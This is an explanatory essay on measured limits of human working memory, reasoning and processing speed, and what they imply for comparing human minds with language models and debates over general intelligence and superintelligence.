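# Computational limits of the human mind and what they imply for judging machine intelligence

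## The limits of human thinking, and the terms needed to discuss them

The computational limits of the human mind are the bounds on how much a person can hold in mind while thinking, how quickly one mental step can follow another, and how large a problem a person can therefore work through unaided. Psychologists have measured these bounds since the 1950s. Computer scientists have identified a different kind of limit, which comes from the problems themselves and applies to any machine. The work required by some problems grows so fast with their size that no known method solves every case exactly in a practical time. People draw incompatible conclusions from these two bodies of work when they argue about artificial intelligence. Some hold that machines should easily surpass a mind with so small a memory. Others answer that a person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation a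 machine can, or that the limits give human intelligence its particular character, or that the mathematical limits apply to machines as much as to people. Judging between these views requires knowing fairly exactly what the limits are and how researchers measured them.

### Where mental arithmetic breaks down

Suppose a person multiplies 4,738 by 6,259 without writing anything down. The school method needs sixteen products of single digits, all of which most ten-year-olds know, and some addition. The person first multiplies 4,738 by 9 to get 42,642. While multiplying 4,738 by 5, with its own carries, they have to remember 42,642, the eight digits of the original numbers, and their place in the procedure. That makes thirteen digits before any carrying. Very often, they then find that they have forgotten 42,642 or remember it with two digits swapped. They still know the tables and the procedure,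 but they have failed to retain an intermediate result. With a pencil, the same person gets the answer, 29,655,142, in a minute or two.

Psychologists call the small store that overflows here working memory. People use it to hold and manipulate information while thinking. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a review of the field, puts the lifetime of its contents at about 15 to 20 seconds. The figure goes back to experiments in the late 1950s by John Brown and by Lloyd and Margaret Peterson. The Petersons gave people three consonants, had them count backwards so that they could not repeat the letters to themselves, and then asked them to recall the letters. People can retain material indefinitely by silently repeating it, but someone halfway through multiplying 4,738 by 5 has little attention to spare for repeating 42,642.

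### Seven items, or four

The best-known figure for the size of this store is seven, from Miller (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. The paper's argument is much more specific than its title.

George Miller compared two kinds of experiment. In the first, called absolute judgment, a person hears one tone, for example, and has to say which of a fixed set it was. Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, and each doubling of the alternatives adds another bit. Listeners never confused tones in sets of two or three, but often did in sets of five or more. Even with fourteen tones in the set, the information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits, equivalent to telling six tones apart perfectly. The limit was 2.3 bits for loudness and 1.9 for saltiness. The average over all the simple stimuli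 Miller could find was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

The other family of experiments measures memory span, the number of items a person can repeat after hearing a list. People manage about seven decimal digits. Miller showed that the match between this seven and the earlier one is no reason to infer a single mechanism, and he suspected it was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, and a word drawn at random from a list of a thousand carries about 10, so a memory with a fixed capacity in bits would hold only two or three such words. But when the psychologist J. R. M. Hayes read out lists at one item a second, people recalled about five words, or some fifty bits, and about nine binary digits, or nine bits. The amount of information varied more than fivefold, while the number of items varied less than twofold. Miller therefore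 measured memory span in items, which he called "chunks".

If memory span is limited by the number of chunks, people should be able to remember more by packing more into each chunk. Miller described a demonstration of this by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits, so that 101 becomes 5 and 000 becomes 0, and to remember the new names. After five or ten minutes of study their spans grew, though by less than calculated, apparently because they were still translating one group when the next arrived. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic. He could remember twelve base-eight digits and repeat back about forty binary digits without error.

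People also group items without being told to, such as the digits of a telephone number, so seven is a doubtful measure of short-term memory's own capacity. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence from experiments that gave people little chance to group items or draw on what they already knew. Typical experiments flash an array of coloured squares too briefly for rehearsal, or make people repeat an irrelevant word aloud while they listen to a list. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items* summarises the result as a capacity of four items, plus or minus one, under these conditions. Stephen Grossberg had argued earlier, on theoretical grounds, that a span of seven with help from long-term memory implied about four without it. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* gives a capacity of three to four objects for visual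 material, with intricate objects harder to retain than simple ones.

The limit of four is not entirely settled. A rival model by Juan Pascual-Leone puts the limit at seven units of attention, and *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments on why the two models disagree. One possible explanation was that longer exposures allow people to do more. In the task associated with the seven-unit model, however, estimates from long and brief presentations were the same on average and highly correlated, so exposure time does not explain the gap in that task. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a unit.

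The limit on working memory may be on bindings, the records of which item goes where, rather than on the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) had people remember word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word chosen at random. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. On this account, people keep the items but lose the bindings. This fits the experience of mental arithmetic rather well, where people tend to put the right digits in the wrong columns.

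### What expertise does to the limit

The classic study of chunking with material other than digits and syllables used chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner a position from the middle of a real game for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it on an empty board. On the first attempt, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and the beginner about four. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared, and everyone placed only a few correctly. Later experiments found that masters keep a small edge even on random boards. The master did better on real positions because years of play had taught him familiar configurations, such as a castled king with its pawns, and he remembered each one as a single chunk. His memory store was evidently no larger than the other players'.

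The human limit of four chunks is hard to compare with a machine's memory because a chunk has no fixed size and can't be converted into bytes. The same person also has a large effective memory in one subject and a tiny one in another. Testing people on unfamiliar material is the right way to isolate the mechanism, but it measures them at close to their worst, so it is a poor guide to what an expert can do at work.

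### How many things a person can relate at once

Reasoning requires people to relate pieces of information as well as store them. To conclude that Ann is taller than Carl, given that Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Carl, a person has to put all three people in one order. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* explains that Graeme Halford and colleagues' theory of such demands defines a task's relational complexity as the number of distinct entities a person must process in parallel to solve it. Most two-year-olds can relate two entities, most five-year-olds can relate three, and young adults can relate at most four.

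To measure the adult limit, Halford's group needed a task that people could not break into smaller pieces, and they chose statistical interactions. Suppose a drug helps young patients more than old ones. Its effect depends on age, which statisticians call a two-way interaction. If that dependence itself differs between men and women, the interaction is three-way, and a reader who looks at any two of the variables alone will miss it. The researchers showed adults bar graphs of invented data with interactions of increasing order. People could handle at most about four-way interactions, according to *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?*, and in the version that Halford's group published in 2005, performance on five-way interactions fell to chance. People also take longer to relate more terms. In an experiment that *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational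 integration* reports, items relating two terms took people 4.4 seconds on average, three terms 7.2 and four terms 9.8.

People nonetheless reason about matters with far more than four variables, and *Planning Following Stroke* describes two ways they do this. One is segmentation, which splits a task into simpler parts to be done in succession. The other is conceptual chunking, which combines several variables into one. For example, velocity relates three quantities (itself, distance and time), but a driver reading a speedometer handles a single number. However, that number doesn't show how speed would change if the journey took twice as long. To work that out, the driver must unpack the concept and handle all three quantities again.

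Long multiplication takes segmentation almost as far as possible. Each step involves at most a couple of digits and a carry, which is comfortably within Halford's limit, but the method produces more intermediate results than working memory can hold. Working around one human limit often means relying more on another limited capacity, or on paper.

### Ten bits a second

Speed is the other measured constraint. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the information throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits a second, though this figure is disputed.

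Their leading example is a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, by Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate, rather than the four or five bits that the number of keys would suggest. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits a second. Markus Meister gave a more intuitive version to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, saying that in the next second the typist could produce any of roughly a thousand different strings of letters. A choice among a thousand possibilities carries about ten bits.

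To test whether slow fingers explain people's low information rates, Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2 to the power 65 arrangements, so knowing which one it is takes about 65 bits. A record-holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second with hardly any movement. In memory contests, one champion memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, at nearly 18 bits a second, and another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, at about 5 bits a second.

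The figure of about 10 bits a second is a loose summary. The activities listed in the paper range from 5 bits a second to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, and reading and speech are also well above 10 on some measures. Much of the spread depends on how much information a word is assumed to carry. A factor of four or five matters little to Zheng and Meister because they are interested in a much larger discrepancy. They calculate that the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, which makes the ratio of sensory input to behavioural output around a hundred million to one. They regard this ratio as largely unexplained.

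Hick's law, a much older finding, supports the same conclusion. It holds that the time a person needs to make a choice rises linearly with the information in the alternatives, so each additional bit adds a roughly constant amount of time. *Artificial Stupidity* lists the law among the human processing limits that engineers might imitate. The paper also mentions the psychological refractory period, a bottleneck in acting that delays a person's response to one signal while they are still responding to an earlier one.

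In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that including processes such as walking could give much higher rates. He and Andrew Pruszynski then published a reply titled *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*. Standing upright or recovering from a stumble takes continuous corrections to many muscles, which a count of keystrokes doesn't measure.

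Zheng and Meister did consider unconscious processing, but mainly the possibility that people might absorb information through their eyes without noticing. They discuss kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to match. Even a kitten that learned its surroundings perfectly would have gained only about two bits of information, because it would have learned only that edges lie within a range of 40 degrees rather than 180. This is a reasonable answer to the idea that the brain secretly stores everything it sees, but it doesn't address other unconscious processing, such as keeping one's balance.

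Both sides can be right, because they count different things. The figure of 10 bits per second measures how fast a person chooses among outcomes that matter to the task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain–computer interfaces, gives the example of solving a Rubik's cube. The solver makes a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires placing the fingers, keeping a grip, coordinating muscles and correcting by touch, but these only carry out the decision and are not counted separately. Counting the control signals they require would give a far larger figure. Jiang adds that every existing estimate comes from behaviour produced through an ordinary body, so how fast the brain could form a series of plans internally remains an open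 empirical question.

Neither count measures how much computation goes into producing an output, which matters for any comparison with computers. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, at less than a thirtieth of a bit per second. Throughput measures only the output, and even a slow output can take a great deal of computation to produce.

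### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, the co-author of the chess study, had already applied such limits to decision-making in the 1950s. He argued that people choose with limited information, time and computing capacity, a condition he named bounded rationality. Economic theory at the time assumed a chooser who knows all the options, works out the consequences of each and takes the best. Simon proposed that people "satisfice" instead: they set a level that would be good enough, look at options one after another, and stop at the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house, for example, will usually accept an offer above a certain figure rather than work out the best possible price over all possible buyers. Later researchers set a more precise standard, the best use of limited time and computation, and they call behaviour that meets it resource-rational. A hurried choice can fall well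 short of the ideal answer and still be resource-rational, if reaching the ideal would have taken more time and computation than the improvement was worth.

### Limits that belong to the problem

The theory of computation starts from an idealised device, the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* defines it as a finite-state machine with an endless tape, on which it can write symbols and later find them again. A finite-state machine can be in one of a fixed number of states at a time, and without the tape those states are all the memory it has. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation a Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete.

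A problem that can be solved given enough time may still take too long in practice, depending on how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps increases like a fixed power of n, such as n squared. It is exponential if each additional item multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, such as two.

| n | n squared | 2 to the power n | Time for 2 to the power n, at one step a second | The same, at a billion steps a second |
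|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | a microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | about 1.07 billion | 34 years | about 1 second |
| 60 | 3,600 | about 1.15 billion billion | 37 billion years | 37 years |

Of the two right-hand columns, one could represent a patient person with a pencil and the other a modest computer. The computer is a billion times faster, but on the exponential problem this only raises the largest case solvable in 30-odd years from n = 30 to n = 60. A computer a billion times faster still would add another thirty items. On the n-squared problem, even the person finishes the largest case in an hour.

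Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it with resources that grow moderately with the problem's size, which usually means in polynomial time. Multiplication is tractable because the school method needs only about n squared single-digit products for two n-digit numbers, which is 16 for four digits and 3,600 for sixty. Someone who cannot multiply 4,738 by 6,259 in their head has therefore run into a limit of working memory rather than an intractable problem.

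Other problems are much harder. One is deciding whether any selection from a list of whole numbers adds up to exactly a given total. With sixty large numbers, anyone can check a proposed selection with one long addition, but the obvious way to find one is to try all 2^60 selections. Cleverer methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every case. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. A fast general method for any NP-hard problem would yield fast methods for all of those problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

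An NP-hard problem can still be manageable in practice. Delivery companies plan routes every morning, even though finding the shortest route is NP-hard. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of a given size, and the inputs that typically occur may be easy. It also concerns exact answers, and for many NP-hard problems a fast method finds an answer that is nearly as good.

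### How a language model works through a problem

The machines in most current comparisons are language models, which have limits of their own. A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes thousands of such rounds. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, normally stay the same throughout, so any information specific to the task has to be in the text.

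The context window is the number of tokens that a language model can take into account at once. In recent models it runs from hundreds of thousands to a million or more, the length of several novels. That seems far larger than the four chunks of human working memory, but a model may not use all the text in its window, and memory tests on language models also complicate the comparison.

A separate limit applies to each round. The model produces a token by running through a fixed number of layers of calculation, and a long chain of dependent steps does not fit into a single pass. If a model must give only the answer to 4,738 times 6,259, it has to get the first digits right before it has written down any of the partial products, rather like the person without a pencil. A chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, lets it spread the calculation over as many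 rounds as it has tokens for. Once the model has written "42,642" (4,738 times 9), every later round can use that number. The text serves as external memory, much as paper does for a person or the tape does for a Turing machine. Developers now train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before they answer.

The result of a test that compares a person with a language model can therefore depend on how much each can store, how many steps each is allowed, whether either has something to write on, or how fast the problem grows.

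## The view that humans are specialised and easy to surpass

Yann LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people's sense of being general is "simply an illusion". LeCun, who was then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind today's language models. He was objecting to the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several companies name as their goal and which usually means a machine that can do whatever people can do. He thinks the term is misleading because human intelligence is highly specialised, The Decoder reports in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS" and Deepmind CEO Hassabis fires back publicly*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

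Many who share LeCun's view that the human mind is specialised also expect machines to surpass it easily. That expectation needs its own support, because something specialised can still be hard to surpass at its speciality. For example, the cheetah is specialised for sprinting, and no other land animal can sprint faster.

### Chess

LeCun's main example is chess. He told the podcast that people are bad at it because they have too little memory and are too slow to explore the tree of possible moves. A typical position has about thirty legal moves, which gives about 900 ways for each side to move once, 810,000 for each to move twice, and 729 million for each to move three times. A person can follow only a few of these branches, so strong players rely on configurations they have learned and on knowing which moves are worth considering.

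The explanation is right about the human constraint but understates how selective the best programs are, since they don't explore every branch either. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun himself describes how a neural network scores the possible moves so that the program explores only the most promising ones. DeepMind reported in 2018 that its program AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, roughly a thousandth of the rate of Stockfish, the conventional program it defeated. Much of AlphaZero's strength therefore came from judging positions well, which human masters also rely on, though it still examined far more positions than any person could.

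*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that LeCun co-wrote, takes the example further. It argues that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. He is clearly not good compared with the best computers, and the paper adds that writing a program much stronger than him is no longer particularly difficult. In the interview, LeCun makes the same point with a $30 gadget that can beat its owner. He also mentions two other tasks that computers now do far better than people: calculating tables of logarithms, which some people once did for a living, and solving integrals symbolically, which science-fiction writers thought would be a good test of a robot's intelligence.

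The example shows that chess can be played far better than the best human plays it, but it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that Carlsen is not "objectively" good. That conclusion compares him with current programs instead of other people, which is still a relative standard. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows how far the best programs fall short of perfect play, and later programs might be much stronger.

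Playing chess better than a grandmaster takes little computation by today's standards, but researchers took decades to find out how to do it. LeCun recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in the 1960s that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

### Blind spots

Chess is a single game, and people may still count as general because they can do many other things. Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two forms of this argument. In the first, an average educated person counts as general because they can plan, move about, think abstractly and understand what they see. In the second, human intelligence counts as general because people can train themselves for nearly any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both forms are circular, because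 they define generality as the range of human abilities and then use those abilities to show that humans are general.

An argument about sampling supports this view. When people list the tasks an intelligent being should manage, they think of tasks that people can at least attempt, so they do well on the list. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes a lecture in which LeCun put this almost as a tautology: the problems people can imagine are the problems people can imagine. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something other animals do well and humans do not. They conclude that people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

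The sampling argument is a good reason to distrust the list, but it does not show how many of the missing tasks matter. There may be important kinds of problem that nobody has thought of because nobody could begin to solve them, or the tasks outside human reach may be mostly useless.

The paper proposes replacing AGI as the field's goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system would have this if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The measure would be how quickly the system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer this measure to a list of tests because the number of possible skills is unlimited, and they see no reason to treat human scores as the natural reference point. They leave "useful" undefined and say their argument does not depend on any particular definition.

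This proposal brings back some of the breadth it was meant to remove, because a system that can learn to beat people at any task people can do must cover the entire range of human abilities. Most definitions of AGI require much the same breadth. The proposal differs in that the system may learn a skill when it needs it, and human ability is no longer the upper limit. The paper also describes humans as having an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the range of tasks they evolved for. If adaptability is the right measure, a chess program's ability to beat Carlsen matters little, because a conventional chess program cannot learn anything else.

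### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun and his co-authors also have a mathematical reason for thinking that nothing can be fully general. Their paper cites the "no free lunch" theorem for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Wolpert had proved one for learning in 1996.

A small case shows how the version for learning works. Suppose a rule assigns yes or no to each of the eight settings of three switches. A learner has seen the correct answers for seven settings and must predict the eighth. Exactly two rules fit those seven answers, one with yes for the last setting and one with no. If all rules are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time whatever method it uses. The theorem extends this to any number of settings. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method predicts unseen cases only as well as guessing.

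To do better, a learner needs assumptions about which rules are likely, called its inductive bias. It might assume, for example, that changing one switch rarely changes the answer. Such an assumption helps on tasks where it is true, but makes learning harder on the rest. LeCun therefore argues that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and that "there can never be a completely general intelligence".

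Goldfeder and colleagues successfully use the theorem against definitions of AGI that cover every computable task. They then restate it in terms of energy. A system that spends a finite amount of energy on a few tasks will do better at them than one that spreads the same energy over infinitely many, since each task's share would shrink towards zero. This is a different argument, because the theorem holds even for a learner with unlimited energy and does not concern how a learner divides its effort. The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task is lost to the others, but someone who learns algebra can use it in physics, engineering and working out a mortgage.

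The paper accepts that learning several tasks together can help when they share a structure, but points to "negative transfer", where tasks compete for the same parts of a network and performance suffers. Its main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The paper argues that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would probably be worse at proteins than a specialist, unless it developed specialised parts internally. Some language models already do something like this, by sending each piece of text through only some of their parameters. This exception matters because a system that contains many specialists and can send each problem to the right one would work like a general system for its users.

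### Counting the functions a brain could compute

In a post on X, LeCun used a counting argument to support the claim that humans are specialised. It concerns tasks that require a yes-or-no answer to an input of n bits, such as deciding whether a pattern of black and white dots contains a face. There are 2^n possible inputs, and a yes-or-no function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are 2^(2^n) such functions. Two input bits give four inputs and 16 functions. Five bits give 32 inputs and more than four billion functions, and with ten bits the number of functions has 309 digits.

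If M bits are enough to describe a device completely, including everything it has learned, the device can compute at most 2^M functions, however it learns and however well it is designed. This is because there are only 2^M different descriptions of that length, and each determines at most one function from input to answer. LeCun applies this to vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits. The number of possible functions is then 2^(2^1,000,000). If each of a hundred trillion connections between neurons takes 32 bits to describe, the whole brain takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so it could compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of these functions. That is practically none of them, because the exponent 2^1,000,000 has over 300,000 digits, while 3.2 × 10^15 has sixteen.

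The arithmetic is correct, but the same limit applies equally to computers. To cover every function of n bits, a device needs a description at least 2^n bits long. At n = 60, that is about 10^18 bits, or roughly 144,000 terabytes. The table gives the largest n at which various devices could cover every function if they wasted nothing.

| Device | Bits available | Largest n with every function covered |
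|---|---|---|
| A language model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10^13 | 43 |
| A brain with a hundred trillion connections of 32 bits each | 3.2 × 10^15 | 51 |
| A data centre with a million terabytes of storage | 8 × 10^18 | 62 |
| A computer storing one bit in every atom of the Earth | about 10^50 | 166 |

None of them comes close to a million. The brain does slightly better than the language model, but the difference means little because the figure of 32 bits per connection is an assumption. By this measure every physical device is extremely specialised, and we cannot use the count to rank machines above people.

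The proportion of all functions that a mind can compute may also not be worth measuring. Nearly all functions of a million bits are patternless lists of answers with no description much shorter than the list itself, and nobody needs to compute them. LeCun makes the related point in the interview that, by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random and only a tiny number of things are simple. People and machines both work on problems with some structure, and neither the counting argument nor the no-free-lunch theorem determines which will do better on those problems.

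Both arguments succeed as objections to the word "general". But LeCun also says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, which is what most people mean by AGI. The Alignment Forum discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* includes the complaint that his objection is therefore purely terminological. That complaint is fair when applied to the two mathematical arguments. The chess example is more substantial because it concerns how efficiently a mind works with limited memory and time. LeCun grants that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but says they would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems.

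### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a fuller case about efficiency in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom fears that machines more intelligent than people could be catastrophic, while LeCun dismisses such warnings, yet both think that human intelligence is far below what is possible. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, sets out the forms of superintelligence that Bostrom distinguishes:

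- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* gives the example of a mind that arrives at general relativity within an hour.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at tasks that can be divided into parts and done at the same time.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. It need not be faster than people at what they already do.

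Bostrom bases his confidence that machines can reach such levels largely on a hardware comparison, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Anything the brain does in under a second can therefore involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence. Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, and light at 300 million. If a signal must travel between any two parts and back within a hundredth of a second, a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, whereas a computer using light could be as big as a dwarf planet.

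Software has further advantages. An engineer can copy a program exactly, change one part to see what happens, or give every copy what one of them has learned, whereas a human child is born knowing nothing its parents learned.

The factor of ten million compares one component with another, but the brain has an enormous number of components working at once. If each of a hundred trillion connections performs just one operation a second, the total is 10^14 operations a second, fifty thousand times the clock rate of a two-gigahertz processor. Bostrom acknowledged in 2014 that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, though the largest supercomputers were reaching the range of plausible estimates. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar comparison between components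 and allows a thousand transistor operations for each neural operation. That would still leave the machine faster by a factor of ten thousand or more, but only if it also had enough transistors to match everything the brain does in parallel. The machine's advantage is clearest for work that has to be done in sequence, such as long multiplication.

Bostrom claims that digital minds could have larger working memories than humans, though he is careful not to compare human working memory directly with a computer's. He suggests that such minds might grasp at once some relationships that people can only work through step by step. For example, a mind that could relate ten variables at a time might immediately understand the five-way interactions that adults in Halford's experiment could not. This is the most interesting form of superiority and also the most speculative. We can easily calculate what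 a faster processor would do for a known algorithm, but nobody knows how many important ideas have too many parts for humans to grasp.

The collective form raises the question of whom a machine has to surpass. A program that outplays Carlsen has beaten one person, but much of human achievement, including science, is the work of many people over generations. A machine could therefore be better than any single scientist and still fall short of the scientific community. It is also uncertain how much a million copies would add. In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, one reader estimates that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blames the way science is organised. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. The estimate is informal, but on either explanation, adding more minds would bring less than proportional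 gains.

### What is difficult for people and what is difficult

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar view of human ability from psychology and biology. They distinguish a relative scale, which compares humans with other animals, from an absolute scale, which runs from zero to whatever physics allows. Humans are far ahead of every other known animal, but may still be quite low on the absolute scale, because nothing in physics rules out a system much more powerful than the brain.

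Korteling and colleagues list the constraints that make this likely. People have a small working memory, forget much of what they learn and cannot do two demanding mental tasks at once. They are also prone to cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement of which the literature describes more than 200. Korteling and colleagues trace many of these to the way neurons work. In lateral inhibition, for instance, active neurons suppress their neighbours, which exaggerates differences. This sharpens the edges of objects in vision, but the same kind of distortion can do harm when someone needs to weigh evidence accurately. The researchers also note that the brain uses less power than a lightbulb, and they estimate that organic brains are millions of times more energy-efficient than computers. Humans would rank much higher on the absolute scale if it measured intelligence per watt.

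Korteling and colleagues warn against judging how much computation a task needs by how difficult people find it. Most people find it much harder to multiply two six-digit numbers than to recognise a friend in a photograph. The multiplication takes a few dozen elementary steps, while recognising the friend takes an enormous number, which the brain carries out without conscious effort. Tying shoelaces involves millions of signals from the eyes, the muscles and the organs of balance.

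The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that engineers could fairly easily make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests at an adult level, but could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, because animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years and natural selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought is, in his words, "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He argued that it needs little computation, and seems hard because people have not had long enough to become good at it.

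LeCun and his co-authors cite Moravec's paradox as evidence that humans are specialised, and it is good evidence. It also explains why chess and calculus, which people regard as signs of high intelligence, were among the first things machines did well. But it counts against the claim that humans are easy to surpass. If Moravec is right, most of what the brain does is perception and movement, and the brain is very hard to beat at both. LeCun himself says that robots still cannot do what any cat can. People would then be easy to surpass only in the abilities they acquired most recently.

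Bostrom instead takes the brain's success at vision as evidence of what specialised hardware can achieve. Seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it. People have no such machinery for engineering, programming or business strategy, so they have to rely on slow, general-purpose thinking. He argues that engineers could build machines with dedicated hardware for these fields, which would give the machines a large advantage over people.

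Moravec's paradox, however, is a poor guide to what will be hard for machines in future, because it draws attention to the tasks on which people and computers differ most. Adding two small numbers is easy for both, and forecasting the weather a month ahead is hard for both, so what is hard for one is not always easy for the other. The tasks that are hard for computers have also changed. Image recognition was a standard example of something computers could not do until deep learning made it routine. In 2021, Korteling and colleagues still expected that interpreting human language would be difficult for AI in the near future because it requires such a wide frame of reference, but language models now do it every day.

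### From one task to another

The case for this view is strong enough to show that human performance is not a natural ceiling. The best human scores reflect the brain's particular memory, speed and evolutionary history, and there is no reason for machines' progress to slow when they reach that level. Chess programs kept improving after they passed the best human players.

One such success is much weaker evidence that a machine will do well at something else. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do somewhat better than average on others, but machines need not follow that pattern. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess but could not play draughts. Goldfeder and colleagues should expect this, because if specialisation is the way to high performance, a superhuman score on one task may be a sign that the system can do little else. A single language model, by contrast, can write programs,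 translate and solve mathematical problems. How far a high score on one of these tasks predicts a high score on another has to be measured, because it cannot be inferred from the size of human working memory or the speed of neurons.

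## The view that human minds are general and lack only time and memory

People who think human minds are general argue that a person with enough paper and patience can compute anything a machine can, because paper makes up for a small working memory and patience makes up for slow thinking. For example, someone who loses track of a number while multiplying in their head can finish with a pencil. Alan Turing supplied the mathematical basis for this view in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936).

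### A person calculating on paper

In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, and Turing's machine is a simplified description of one. Turing pictured this person writing in the squares of a child's arithmetic book, then replaced the page with a single long strip, since calculation doesn't require a second dimension. He assumed a finite set of symbols, because with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. He assumed a limit on how many squares the person can take in at once. Nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. He also assumed finitely many "states of mind", which record where the person has reached in the procedure. At each step the person changes at most one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. What they see and their current state of mind determine what they do.

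A finite table can therefore list everything the person will do in every situation, and a machine can follow the table. This shows that a machine can do whatever a person can do by a definite method. The view that human minds are general depends on the converse, that a person can do whatever a Turing machine can, which is easier to see. To imitate a Turing machine, a person reads one symbol, finds the matching row of the table, writes what it specifies, moves one square and notes the new state. For example, to add one to a binary number, the person starts at the right-hand digit. If the digit is 1, the person changes it to 0, moves one square left and applies the same rules again. If the square holds 0 or is blank, the person writes 1 and stops. This turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), and the same rules work on a number with a million digits.

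Harder computations need longer tables, and some might be too long for anyone to learn. Turing's universal machine solves this problem. Its one fixed table lets it read the table of any other machine from its tape and do what that machine would do. A person who learns the universal machine's table can carry out any computation, given written instructions and enough paper. They don't even have to remember their place. Turing imagined someone who does a single step, leaves a note explaining how to do the next step and write the next note, then goes away and forgets it. A different person could do each step.

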